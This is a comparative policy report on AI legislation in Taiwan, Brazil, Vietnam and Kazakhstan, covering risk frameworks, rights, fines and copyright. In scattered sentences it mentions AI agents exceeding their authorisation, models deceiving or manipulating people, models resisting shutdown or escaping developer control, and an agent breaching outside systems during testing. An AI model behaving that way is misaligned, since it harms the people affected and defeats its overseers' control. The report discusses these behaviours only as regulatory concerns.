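The Ministry of Digital Affairs issued version 1.0 of its risk classification framework on 7 July 2026, with immediate effect. The ministry had aimed for the first quarter of the year. The full text, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026), is a procedure for sector authorities to follow when they write rules. It excludes military AI. An authority works through four steps:

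1. It lists the ways in which its industry uses AI or plans to, with the technology involved and the people who develop, deploy, use or feel the effects of each system.
2. It checks every use against a table of 20 types of risk. Eight are flaws in the system itself, such as bias or security holes. Six arise in use, such as over-reliance or deepfake fraud, and six are effects on society, such as worse jobs or high energy consumption.
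3. It judges whether the use could seriously harm national security, fundamental rights, life, property, social order or the environment. If so, the use is high-risk. The possibility of harm is enough, and the authority must ignore any safeguards that already exist. If it cannot tell yet, it has to monitor the use and assess it again later.
4. It compares each risk with existing law and fills the gaps. Its options range from industry codes and training to disclosure rules, outside audits, prior approval and, where current technology cannot control the risk, a ban. It must also consider what society would lose by not using the AI.

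Suppose the Ministry of Labor applied these steps to software that ranks job applicants. Its list would include the developer, the employer and the applicants, who are affected without being users. In the second step it would probably identify bias, opaque decisions and misuse of personal data as risks. The third step would be fairly easy, because the framework's examples of serious harm to fundamental rights include systematic discrimination in recruitment. The ministry would have to classify the software as high-risk even though the Employment Service Act and the data protection law already apply to hiring, because it would consider those laws only in the fourth step. Whatever it concluded about them, it would have to require a warning and settle who is liable to a wrongly rejected applicant, and it could also demand an outside audit.

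Unlike South Korea's guideline, Taiwan's test has no exception for software that leaves the final decision to a person, and its forms include people in the applicant's position from the start. But the Korean duties are already law, while a Taiwanese applicant gets nothing new until the Ministry of Labor completes the procedure and writes a rule.

The framework's list of risks is surprisingly up to date on frontier AI. It covers dangerous capabilities, including deception, manipulation and acquiring resources without human help, as well as agents that exceed their authorisation. The framework also warns that several agents can trigger one another in ways neither developers nor users expected. Its examples of serious harm include an AI that produces information about controlled dangerous substances or helps someone obtain such information. The Korean decree, by contrast, starts from an amount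 of computation and never mentions agents.

Authorities assess one use at a time within their own industries, which works poorly for a general-purpose model that has thousands of uses and belongs to no single industry. None of the four steps involves testing the model itself. A health regulator could conclude that agents might issue dangerous instructions in a hospital and set conditions for the hospital or the supplier, but it would have no obvious way to make the developer in California change the model. The digital ministry does run an evaluation centre for AI products and systems, which helps authorities decide what is high-risk.

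### Sector rules so far

The clearest sector measure since the Act took effect is a recommendation from the broadcasting regulator. On 10 June 2026 it advised news media to disclose AI-generated content clearly and consistently, according to Focus Taiwan's *Broadcast media regulator issues guidelines on AI-generated content* (2026). Taiwan also has guidelines on AI in finance.

The binding rules are older than the Act. In 2023 the legislature amended the Criminal Code to raise the penalties for fraud with computer-generated images or voices and to make deepfake sexual imagery a separate crime. For Taiwan, the law firm Morrison Foerster's list of AI laws by country includes those amendments, the Act and the framework, but no sector regulation. Tseng explains in *Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework* that the framework does not itself bind developers or the companies that use their systems,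 but later rules based on it will. The framework was only five months old in early December, so the lack of such rules is not yet a sign of failure.

### What Taiwan borrowed

Taiwan's seven principles correspond one for one to the seven requirements in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, although the order and some of the wording differ. The law's definition of AI also looks European. Like the definition in the EU AI Act, and unlike the one in an American statute of 2020, it refers to "explicit or implicit" objectives and includes content among the outputs. Tseng, in *Taiwan's strategic leap into AI*, also finds it close to the EU definition, while 周 (2026), in *「人工智慧基本法」簡介*, an introduction for hospital staff, traces it to the American statute.

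The term "high-risk" and the idea of risk-based rules come from the same tradition, but the drafters left out most of what gives them force in Europe. Taiwan's Act has no fines, and it leaves sector authorities to list the high-risk uses and set the duties. The framework sorts risks by kind and separates only high-risk from everything else, instead of copying the EU's tiers of risk. A deputy digital minister has publicly stressed that this difference is deliberate, according to Fngi (2026), in *Day 4｜MODA 風險分類框架 × GCP 原生控制對照*, a post on a Taiwanese forum for IT workers.

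While Taiwan was preparing its law, the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES published an article on the disputes over South Korea's AI law, Chiang and Chan's *Lessons from South Korea as Taiwan prepares AI basic law*. In it, a Korean professor warns that a single system could fall under the rules for high-impact, high-performance and generative AI all at once. The article also criticises the Korean law for leaving unclear whether the "user" of diagnostic software is the device maker, the hospital, the doctor or the patient. Chiang and Chan conclude that Taiwan needs clear definitions and a predictable framework.

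Taiwan has so far avoided disputes like Korea's because it gives companies no duties. Its Act does not define high-risk AI, and the framework's test of possible "serious harm" is no more precise than the Korean wording, so different authorities could easily apply it differently. If they start to write binding rules, disputes over definitions will probably follow.

### A model for Asia?

Mok and Chu, researchers at Stanford and Harvard, argue that other Asian countries should copy the Act. They think Taiwan needs to be a trustworthy partner in the AI supply chain, and that a predictable law without penalties helps it be one at a low cost to companies. They like that the Act names a central authority first and lets the ministries add detail later. They also praise Article 11, which gives priority to new technology and services when laws conflict, as long as the seven principles are respected.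 They expect Japan to be the first country to follow, although Japan had already passed its own AI promotion law, also without penalties, in May 2025.

章 doubts that Article 11 can do this. Under Taiwan's general rules on legislation, a specific law takes precedence over a general one, and a basic act has no special rank, so a copyright statute would prevail over the Act's preference for innovation. The article also requires the government to "provide" fair use of training data, which only the legislature or the courts can do. 章, a copyright specialist who wants developers to pay authors, has a reason to read the article narrowly, but his point about precedence doesn't depend on that. If he is right, companies can't rely on the Act's promises any more than citizens can rely on its protections.

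He thinks the Act's worst fault is that it does not state what rights people have when AI affects them, and he sees the absence of penalties as a lesser one. Mok and Chu concede much of this, and find it unclear how the government will fulfil the Act's ideals on rights or what part civil society will have in writing and monitoring the rules.

The Act is a reasonable model for a government that wants to divide the work among its ministries before it regulates anyone. It produced a risk framework within six months and set a deadline for completing the legal review. It offers very little as a model for dealing with frontier developers, because the only duty that might reach them is a warning label, which is required only after a Taiwanese authority decides that a product needs one.

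### The four questions

The Act and the framework are both in force, but neither puts an enforceable duty on frontier developers. Neither the law firms nor the Act's supporters name a developer that has changed its practice because of the Act. The first effect on an American company will probably be indirect, when a financial or health regulator in Taiwan demands audits or warnings for products built on the company's model. Any such rules should exist by January 2028 if the ministries meet their deadline. Taiwan has much more leverage over these companies through the chips that TSMC makes for them, but the Act does not address chip supply.

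## Brazil: a European-style bill that has not passed

Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, would do far more than Taiwan's Act. It would ban some uses of AI, give rights to people affected by AI systems, regulate general-purpose models and make developers pay for copyrighted training data. The Senate approved it on 10 December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, has still not voted on it, so it is not law.

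### From the jurists to the Senate

A commission of jurists spent a year on the first draft and studied foreign laws. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023. A law firm's memo, Campos Thomaz's *Projeto de Lei Sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), describes it as largely inspired by European legislation. The EU's AI Act was still a draft at the time and was not adopted until 2024.

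*The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) describes how the Senate then softened the bill. Zanatta and Rielli work for Data Privacy Brasil, an organisation that helped write the first draft and campaigned for the bill, but the final text confirms their account of the changes. Senators dropped the plan for a single AI regulator and relied on existing agencies. At the request of the industry confederation CNI, the rapporteur (the member who writes the report on a bill) removed rules on mass layoffs. He also removed workers' right to take part in impact assessments. Google and Meta also resisted the bill, according to the news site Brasil de Fato.

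The final vote was symbolic, with no recorded tally, and three senators declared their opposition, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs*. Some later accounts wrongly call the vote unanimous.

### Banned and high-risk uses

Like the EU AI Act, the bill sorts uses of AI by risk. The final text, issued in the name of the National Congress (2024), bans uses of "excessive risk":

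- inducing people to harm themselves or others, or exploiting their vulnerabilities to that end
- predicting crimes from a person's character or past behaviour
- producing child sexual abuse material, or making it easier to produce
- social scoring by public authorities, if it is illegitimate or disproportionate
- autonomous weapons
- live biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for certain police work and for finding missing people

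Most of these bans are on the EU's list as well. The Senate voted to ban systems that produce child abuse material two years before the EU's own ban took effect. The ban on autonomous weapons would mostly affect police forces and private security firms, because Article 1 exempts systems built and used only for national defence.

Article 14 lists twelve high-risk uses, among them hiring and firing, student selection, access to essential services, medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, emotion recognition and border control. Software that performs a narrow procedural task, or has no influence on the decision, does not count as high-risk. Unlike the EU's list, Brazil's does not name credit scoring, so regulators would have to decide whether a loan is an essential service. They could also add uses to the list after a public consultation.

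Under the bill, companies that develop or use a high-risk system must test it, keep records and reduce discriminatory bias. They must also carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, which covers what the system could do to people's fundamental rights and how the company will limit the harm. They must complete the assessment before launch and keep it up to date, and its conclusions are public except for trade secrets. A public body that cannot substantially reduce the risks it finds must stop using the system.

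### Rights for the people affected

The Brazilian bill protects the "affected person or group", whereas South Korea's Act protects the "user" of a system, who may be the company that bought it. The bill's chapter on rights comes before its chapters on companies. Anyone dealing with an AI system would have the right to know that they are doing so, the right to privacy and the right not to suffer unlawful discrimination. If the system is high-risk, people would also have the right to get an explanation, challenge the result and have a person review it.

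Under the bill, a job applicant rejected by hiring software could ask for a free explanation in plain language and then demand a human review. She could complain to the regulator or go to court, alone or as part of a group. If the way the software works made her claim for damages excessively hard to prove, the judge would have to shift the burden of proof to the company.

Two clauses weaken her position. Trade secrets limit what the explanation must contain, and a company may omit human supervision if it shows that supervision would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, though it would then have to find an effective alternative. Even so, she would get more from this bill than from any of the Asian laws described so far.

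### General-purpose and systemic-risk models

Every developer of a general-purpose or generative system must document how it developed the system and assess its likely risks, including systemic risk. If there is systemic risk, Article 30 adds duties that the developer must meet before commercial release. It must:

- describe the model and document the tests it ran to identify and manage foreseeable risks
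- document the risks that it could not remove
- use only lawfully collected data and publish a summary of the training data
- limit the system's use of energy and resources
- write instructions that other firms can understand

The bill defines systemic risk as possible harm from a general-purpose and generative system with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. It sets no compute threshold, so it avoids South Korea's problem of a threshold that misses some of the most capable models. But the developer makes the first assessment and has an incentive to find that its model poses no systemic risk. The regulator could reclassify the model, but only if it had enough information to justify doing so.

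Article 30 mainly requires documentation. A developer that has tested its model and documented the remaining dangers may release it, even if those dangers are serious. An earlier version required developers of generative AI to identify, analyse and mitigate foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment and the integrity of information. Zanatta and Rielli found that the text the committee approved five days before the Senate vote no longer included this duty.

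A less conspicuous sentence in Article 13, which may matter more to frontier developers, would require the developers of all AI systems to take measures against the use of their systems for the banned purposes. A chatbot company would therefore need safeguards against child abuse material and harmful manipulation, whether or not its model posed systemic risk. The bill does not specify how effective the safeguards must be.

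Companies must also report serious incidents, such as a threat to life or an interruption of critical infrastructure. This duty begins only once the sector regulator has set a deadline and defined what counts as serious. (The bill calls the companies "AI agents", which has nothing to do with software agents.)

### Regulators and fines

The National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) would coordinate a network of regulators. Agencies such as the telecoms regulator Anatel and the central bank would write and enforce AI rules in their own sectors, and ANPD would cover activities that have no regulator. General-purpose models belong to no sector, so they would probably fall to ANPD. ANPD could order audits of high-risk systems and, with sector regulators, investigate them.

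The maximum fine is 50 million reais per violation, about 9 million dollars. For companies, the fine is also limited to 2 percent of the group's revenue in Brazil in the previous year. The wording makes 50 million the total limit, so the lower figure seems to apply. A group would need 2.5 billion reais of Brazilian revenue before it could face the full fine. Anthropic takes in 50 million reais in about 70 minutes, compared with nine seconds for the Korean fine and eleven days for the European one.

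Regulators could also suspend a system, temporarily or permanently, or ban a company from processing certain databases. These powers would worry a large developer more than the fine. Unlike the Korean Act, the bill does not require foreign companies to appoint a local representative, and it does not specify how ANPD would collect a fine from a foreign company with no assets in Brazil.

The main differences from the EU AI Act are as follows:

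| Subject | Brazilian bill | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Banned for public authorities | Banned for companies too |
| Emotion recognition | High-risk | Banned at work and in schools, otherwise high-risk |
| Rights of affected people | Explanation, challenge and human review | Explanation of certain high-risk decisions |
| Who assesses the impact on rights | Developers and users of high-risk systems | Mainly public bodies and providers of public services |
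| Test for systemic risk | Effect on fundamental rights | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission |
| Duties for systemic-risk models | Mostly documentation | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| Copyright | Summary of protected works, right to refuse, payment | Summary of training content, policy that respects opt-outs |
| Liability for damage | Existing civil and consumer law, with help for victims on proof | No rules |
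| Supervisor of general-purpose models | ANPD with sector regulators | The Commission's AI Office |
| Highest fine | 50 million reais or 2 percent of Brazilian revenue | 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover |

Like the EU's Act, the bill would take effect in stages. The oversight system would start on publication, the bans and the duties for general-purpose AI after 180 days, and most of the rest after 730 days. If the bill became law in January 2027, its high-risk rules would apply from around the start of 2029, more than a year after the EU's first high-risk rules.

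### Payment for training data

The most distinctive part of the bill is the section on copyright. Developers must publish a summary of the protected works they used, and rights holders may forbid the use of their work. Commercial developers that use protected works must pay. Rights holders can negotiate directly or collectively, and the price should reflect the size of the AI company and how much its output competes with the original. Libraries, museums, universities and research bodies may use works for non-commercial research without permission or payment, unless they have ties to a for-profit AI company.

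The payment rule covers every kind of protected content, so news publishers would benefit as copyright owners. Foreign owners would be paid only if their country gives Brazilians equivalent protection. An American newspaper would get nothing unless American law entitled Brazilian authors to similar payments.

Musicians, writers and actors campaigned hard for this section. Chico Buarque, Caetano Veloso and Fernanda Torres signed an open letter to the senators. Senator Marcos Rogério proposed deleting the section on the grounds that the subject was too complex to settle in this bill, but the rapporteur refused. The dispute continued in the Chamber. Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026) reports that speakers at a hearing in August 2026 wanted the law to protect journalism and copyright without holding back innovation. Sérgio Branco,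 a director of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, supported transparency about training data but warned against requirements that would discourage companies from developing models in Brazil.

He is warning about a real weakness. Frontier developers train their models abroad, and the copyright section does not settle whether it applies to training outside Brazil. If the courts decided it doesn't, Brazilian developers would pay for Brazilian books and newspapers while OpenAI and Google used them for free. If they decided it does, Brazil would have one of the few AI rules that affect how a foreign developer builds its model, though the rule would affect the developer's costs and not safety.

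### Social media algorithms

The senators kept the algorithms that choose what people see on social media off the high-risk list, a controversial decision according to Brownpipe's *Senado aprova marco regulatório para inteligência artificial no Brasil*. They also made it difficult for regulators to add these algorithms later. The rapporteur removed threats to the integrity of information, freedom of expression and the democratic process from the criteria for new high-risk uses, citing the protection of free expression. He then inserted Article 77, under which only a separate law can regulate the circulation of online content where free expression is at stake, including the use of AI to moderate and recommend posts.

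The EU AI Act does not list social media feeds as high-risk either, but the EU already regulates them through its Digital Services Act.

### Why the Chamber has not voted

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, three months after approving it, according to the Senado Federal's record. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, set up a special committee in April. Its work plan (Comissão Especial, *Plano de Trabalho*, 2025) scheduled hearings from June to September, followed by a report from the deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro. The committee was still holding seminars in late November.

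In December 2025 the government sent Congress a companion bill to set up the oversight system and formally make ANPD its coordinator. It probably did so because Brazil's constitution lets only the president propose laws that create federal bodies. To respect this limit, the Senate's text only "authorises" the government to create the system. The companion bill gave the deputies a second text to reconcile with the main one.

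Motta and Ribeiro then agreed on a timetable, with the report due on 19 May 2026 and a vote of the full Chamber on 27 May. They missed both dates. *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), an alert from the law firm TozziniFreire, attributes the repeated delays to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the electoral calendar. On 9 June Motta ruled out a vote that week. Ribeiro was still writing his report, and Motta wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). An agreement mattered because a bill that the Chamber amends goes back to the Senate, which could restore its own version.

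By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October general elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). The elections explain the delay since the summer, but not why there was no report in May, a year after the committee started work. Disagreement over the content, most visibly over copyright, is the better explanation. Competing proposals probably also slowed the bill. By 1 October deputies had attached 37 of them to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

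The most ambitious of the other AI bills is PL 2668/2025, which the Chamber's communication committee approved in August 2026. It would also make ANPD the main regulator and create a high-risk category, according to GDA's *Brasil foca mais em risco imediato do que no 'existencial'*, a reprint from the newspaper O Globo. High-risk systems would need regular audits, by independent bodies or by specialists inside the company. People who use unlabelled AI content for fraud, election manipulation or certain other crimes could go to prison for up to eight years. The bill must pass three more committees before it reaches the full Chamber, so it is further from becoming law than the Senate's bill. A narrower bill on the rights of AI consumers cleared the science and technology committee in June, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

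The Senate's AI bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November 2026, after the elections, according to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026). In early December, the deputies passed a competition bill that would stop large technology platforms from favouring their own products. That bill now goes to the Senate, according to *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* (Vilanova, 2026). The current Chamber's term ends on 31 January 2027, so the AI bill may well be left to newly elected deputies.

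### The rules that apply in the meantime

Brazilian regulators have not waited for Congress. ANPD runs a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies test products under its supervision. It chose three companies:

- Metatext, whose product protects autonomous AI agents against security threats
- Synapse AI, which manages railway traffic in real time
- Prevvine Tecnologia, which makes a medical assistant based on customised language models

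The first cycle began on 18 March 2026 and dealt mostly with setting up test environments and identifying legal and technical obstacles. ANPD's July report found that the companies needed better communication with the University of São Paulo's AI centre, which takes part in the programme. Later cycles cover security, transparency and data governance, and the programme ends this month. ANPD is learning how to supervise AI, which it will need to know if the bill passes, but the participating companies adapt or protect models rather than train the most capable ones.

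The medical rules are the strictest. A resolution of the Federal Council of Medicine, in force since 26 August 2026, treats AI as a support tool and leaves the final decision on diagnosis and treatment to the doctor. AI systems may not directly give patients a diagnosis, prognosis or treatment decision. Hospitals and clinics that develop or buy AI must have internal procedures for its safety and quality. But the council regulates the medical profession, so the resolution is unlikely to apply to a general chatbot that someone asks about a rash at home.

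Since 2025, Anatel has required telecoms companies to follow eight principles when they use AI, including fairness, privacy, transparency and explainability. The securities regulator created a division in July 2026 to write guidelines on advanced computing, and the electoral court had its own AI rules for the 2026 campaign. TozziniFreire considers these measures a sign of where the law is heading and advises companies to prepare now. Sector regulators can thus act without a general law, but their rules mostly bind the hospitals, telecoms operators and campaigns that use AI, not the developers of the underlying models.

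### Loss of control over advanced models

Government experts in Brazil discuss existential risk and losing control of autonomous agents, but according to O Globo the Brazilian debate is mostly about disinformation, manipulated images of minors, algorithmic discrimination and jobs. The bill reflects that emphasis. It defines systemic risk by harm to rights, and its duties for general-purpose AI do not mention models that act against their developer's instructions or resist being shut down.

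The supporters' examples of dangerous AI also come from everyday life. Zanatta and Rielli illustrate the bans with an app that shows young people how to make drugs from cleaning products and a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself. California's SB 53 instead focuses on expert-level help with biological weapons and models that escape their developers' control.

The bill would probably not have applied to the breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, because Article 1 exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. Tests "under real conditions" must still follow the law, and a regulator could argue that a test met that description once the model reached outside systems. The developers would reply that they never intended to test under real conditions.

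O Globo's article compares the audits in PL 2668/2025 with the independent evaluation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for. The comparison overstates the similarity, because a company could have its own staff do the audits, and because the audits cover systems that the bill classes as high-risk, not frontier models as such.

Brazil's priorities are understandable, since deepfakes and biased hiring software already harm Brazilians and the country's regulators can act against both. But the bill also puts duties on developers of models with systemic risk, and its drafters could have included loss of control in those duties without weakening anyone's rights.

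### The four questions

The Senate's bill is not in force. It would require frontier developers to document risks, take measures against banned uses and pay for training data, among other duties, and it would let ANPD suspend their services. Neither the bill's supporters nor the law firms that follow it name a developer that has changed its safety practice in anticipation. The sandbox is the main Brazilian measure that currently deals with the security of AI agents, and none of the three companies in it is a frontier developer.

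## Vietnam and Kazakhstan: general AI laws passed quickly

Kazakhstan and Vietnam both passed general AI laws in late 2025, while Brazil's bill was still in committee. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, signed its law on 17 November 2025, and it took effect on 18 January 2026. Vietnam's National Assembly passed its law on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Both laws take their risk levels and many of their bans from the EU AI Act. Neither imposes special duties on general-purpose or frontier models, although an early Vietnamese draft did.

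### Vietnam's law

In late August 2025 Vietnam's government told the Ministry of Science and Technology to draft an AI law. The ministry published a draft a month later and closed the consultation on 20 October, the day the National Assembly's session opened. Seven weeks later 429 of 434 deputies voted for the law, according to Viet Nam News' *Vietnam’s National Assembly passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence* (2025). The new law replaced the AI chapter of a digital technology law that the Assembly had passed in June, after that chapter had been in force for two months.

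Vietnam's draft followed the EU more closely than the final law does. Baker McKenzie found that the draft put duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and also required adversarial testing, cybersecurity measures and incident reports for models with systemic risk. It also allowed fines based on worldwide revenue. The final text, translated by the government news portal VGP in *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), contains none of these provisions. It mentions general-purpose models only as something the state should build. According to the legal site index.vn, the implementing decree classifies AI systems and covers models only when they are part of a specific system.

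Providers put their own systems into one of three classes:

- High-risk systems could significantly harm life, health, people's rights, public interests or national security.
- Medium-risk systems could confuse or manipulate users who do not realise that they are dealing with AI.
- Low-risk systems are all the others.

Suppose an American company sells Vietnamese banks software that approves or refuses loans. Automatic credit decisions are on the government's list of 46 high-risk systems, along with surgical robots and software that ranks students (Le Courrier du Vietnam, *Publication de la liste des 46 systèmes d’IA à haut risque*, 2026). The company must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Before launch, it must notify the ministry and show that the system meets these requirements, either through its own assessment or, for certain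 listed systems, through an outside certifier. It also needs a legal contact point in Vietnam, and a commercial presence or authorised representative there if the system requires outside certification.

If the software harms a customer even though everyone followed the rules, the bank pays compensation and can then try to recover the money from the company.

OpenAI would face lighter requirements for ChatGPT, which would probably be medium-risk. The company would have to file its classification, tell users they are dealing with AI and mark generated sound, images and video in machine-readable form. It would not need to appoint a representative, because Vietnam bases that duty on the risk class, which the provider initially assigns, rather than on company size as South Korea does.

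The law also bans using AI to manipulate people systematically through simulated persons or events in ways that cause serious harm, to exploit vulnerable groups, or to produce falsified content that could seriously harm national security or public order. It prohibits disabling human oversight as well.

Companies must report serious incidents. The decree, in force since 1 May 2026, gives them 72 hours in urgent cases and five working days in others, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). This duty probably would not apply if an agent escaped from a test in California and attacked a Vietnamese firm, because the law covers foreign companies that take part in AI activities "in Viet Nam".

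The law leaves the size of the fines to the government. The Ministry of Science and Technology has drafted fines of up to 200 million dong (under 8,000 dollars) for organisations in the digital technology industry, but it is unclear whether they would apply to violations of the AI law. Authorities can already suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, which would cost a large company far more.

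### Kazakhstan's law

The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also has three risk levels, but a system's level depends on what would happen if it broke down or stopped. It is high-risk if the result could be an emergency or serious damage to defence, the economy or people's lives. This test is sensible for software that runs a power grid but works badly for hiring software that rejects women, because if that software stopped, staff would read the applications themselves. The owner would probably put it in a lower class, however many applicants it had wronged. Kazakh lawyers describe the model as European, but the EU's high-risk tier covers hiring software because of what it does to applicants when it is running.

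Kazakhstan's law also sorts systems by autonomy. The highest level is for systems whose decisions people cannot correct or cancel, and the law leaves the regulation of these systems to other statutes. This is the closest the law comes to addressing loss of control of AI. Kazakhstan supported the September 2026 call for international control of advanced AI, but its law defines an AI model as software for "specialized tasks", a definition that fits frontier models poorly.

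The law requires "owners" and "possessors" of AI systems to manage risks, update their risk assessment at least once a year, keep documentation and support users. It bans seven capabilities, including manipulation, social scoring, reading emotions without consent and producing content that other laws prohibit. Users must know when AI has produced a product or service. Anyone distributing synthetic media must add both a machine-readable mark and a warning people can perceive.

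Kazakhstan's law gives foreign providers no duties of their own and does not require them to have a representative. Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026), in *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan*, point out that the law does not define a developer or distinguish suppliers such as OpenAI from the local firms that integrate their models. A Kazakh bank that builds a service on an American model could therefore be the "owner" that must explain the results, even though it knows little about how the model produces them.

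The law doesn't name the responsible ministry. When it passed, the obvious candidate was the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development, which Tokayev had created in September 2025.

Kazakhstan's fines are the smallest so far. *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulitin) lists fines for a large company of 432,500 tenge (about $890) for a first offence and 865,000 tenge (about $1,780) for a repeat. Anthropic's revenue per second is more than the larger fine. The two offences are failing to disclose AI-generated content and causing harm through AI, including by producing false or discriminatory information. A company that never classified its system or assessed its risks would apparently commit neither offence unless the system caused harm.

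### What the drafters changed

Setting individual clauses beside their models shows where the copying is close and where a small change matters.

| Clause | Closest model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam: definition of an AI system | EU AI Act, Article 3 | Nearly identical, but the official translation seems to require that a system can adapt after release; in the EU it only may |
| Vietnam: ban on exploiting vulnerable people | EU AI Act, Article 5 | Names ethnic minorities and people without full legal capacity |
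| Vietnam: labels on deepfakes | EU AI Act, Article 50; South Korea, Article 31 | Almost none; artistic works may carry a label that does not spoil them |
| Kazakhstan: ban on social scoring | EU AI Act, Article 5 | Drops the condition that the score must lead to unjustified treatment; allows whatever other laws permit |
| Kazakhstan: ban on reading emotions | EU AI Act, Article 5 | Applies everywhere, not only at work and in schools, but consent lifts it |
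| Kazakhstan: ban on untargeted scraping | EU AI Act, Article 5 | Covers all personal data, where the EU covers facial images |

The last change could matter most to frontier developers. The EU bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or security cameras. The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On amendments and additions to some legislative acts* (2025), a companion to the AI law, bans building any database by indiscriminately extracting personal data from public sources. Developers train language models on enormous numbers of web pages, many of which contain names and personal details, so the ban, read literally, could cover collecting that training data. The drafters very probably did not intend this, and a developer in California has little reason to worry about it, but a Kazakh university that wants to train its own model might.

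Some clauses also resemble Chinese rules. China's 2022 regulation on synthetic media forbids using the technology to endanger national security or disturb public order, much like Vietnam's ban on falsified content. Since September 2025 China has required both visible labels and hidden marks, as Kazakhstan now does. But EU rules include both kinds of marking too, so the resemblance doesn't prove that anyone copied from China. When Vietnam's science minister presented the bill, he named the EU and South Korea as models for the high-risk rules and Japan as the model for industry support, according to VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence*.

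### State data, computing and content

The parts with no obvious European original mostly concern the state's own role. Vietnam plans public computing capacity, a national AI database, a development fund, and language models for Vietnamese and minority languages. Important applications in essential sectors must run on national AI infrastructure once the prime minister has listed them. This gives Vietnam some leverage over foreign developers, because a model that runs only on its developer's servers abroad might not qualify. But the infrastructure can include private data centres, so a developer could probably comply by hosting its model, unchanged, with a Vietnamese partner.

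The operator of Kazakhstan's national AI platform collects "data libraries" for training, provides computing power and gives priority to sectors chosen by the government. Most state bodies must give the operator access to their data. Restricted data may only go into systems that are not connected to public networks, which favours open-weight models over American cloud services.

Both states also use their AI laws to support existing controls on speech. In May 2026 Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security proposed stricter penalties for AI-made fake news in a draft decree on cybersecurity and personal data, according to Viet Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026). The government issued the decree on those subjects in August. In Kazakhstan the authorities held 59 people liable for spreading false information in the first five months of 2026, according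 to Interior Ministry figures in the newspaper Caravan. Caravan does not connect these cases to the AI law, but they show that the police already know how to enforce rules against false information.

### Why they moved faster than Brazil

Brazil's bill needs agreement between two chambers in which no party has a majority, and it was still pending when an election year began. Vietnam has one legal party and one chamber, whose deputies had little left to decide once the Politburo, the party's leadership, had issued its resolutions. Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam’s first AI Law to take effect from March 2026* (2025) describes the law as an urgent requirement to put those resolutions into legal form.

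Kazakhstan's parliament has two chambers, but they agreed quickly. On the companion bill that introduced the fines, the lower house voted on 24 September 2025, the Senate on 23 October and the lower house again on 29 October, according to the Kazakh Senate's record. Tokayev had made digital technology a priority and declared 2026 the Year of Digitalisation and AI.

The laws also avoided disputes by leaving them for later. Vietnam's law repeatedly instructs the government to "elaborate", and Kazakhstan's leaves compensation for damage to the Civil Code, which has no special rules on AI. Kazakhstan's law covers copyright, the most visible dispute in Brazil, in one article. Developers may train on a work unless its owner has forbidden this in machine-readable form, much as in the EU, and they owe no special payment.

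### Copied rules and scarce specialists

Critics of legal borrowing often argue that a copied law works poorly if the regulator has few people who understand the technology. Vietnam's experience offers some support for this. From 1 March 2026, providers had to notify the ministry of new medium- and high-risk systems through a national portal. Tilleke & Gibbins reports that by 5 June the ministry had neither launched the portal nor announced another formal way to submit the notices. According to Morrison Foerster, the list of high-risk systems took effect on 15 August, five and a half months after the duties that depended on it.

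Kazakhstan's difficulties are less visible because less has happened there. Rustembekova and Zhagalov (2026), in *The current state of legal regulation of artificial intelligence*, argue that the country adopted a largely European approach without the mechanisms to enforce it. Courts have no standards for expert evidence about AI and no procedure for getting access to an AI model. They also blame the speed of adoption, which left no time to see how similar rules worked in practice.

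A shortage of specialists is too simple an explanation for the late portals and lists, which could just as easily be the result of haste. The EU has far more specialists and still had to postpone its high-risk rules, and South Korea published its guidelines only on the day its law took effect. Nobody has published a count of AI specialists in the Vietnamese or Kazakh ministries that would allow a proper comparison.

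Copied rules differ in how much expertise it takes to enforce them. An inspector can check whether a video carries a label without knowing how the model works, but checking whether a bank's risk management is adequate requires someone who can test the system. Vietnam avoids part of this problem by having providers classify their own systems, and the portal is supposed to issue an identification code automatically. This saves staff, but the ministry learns about a wrong classification only if it inspects the system or something goes wrong.

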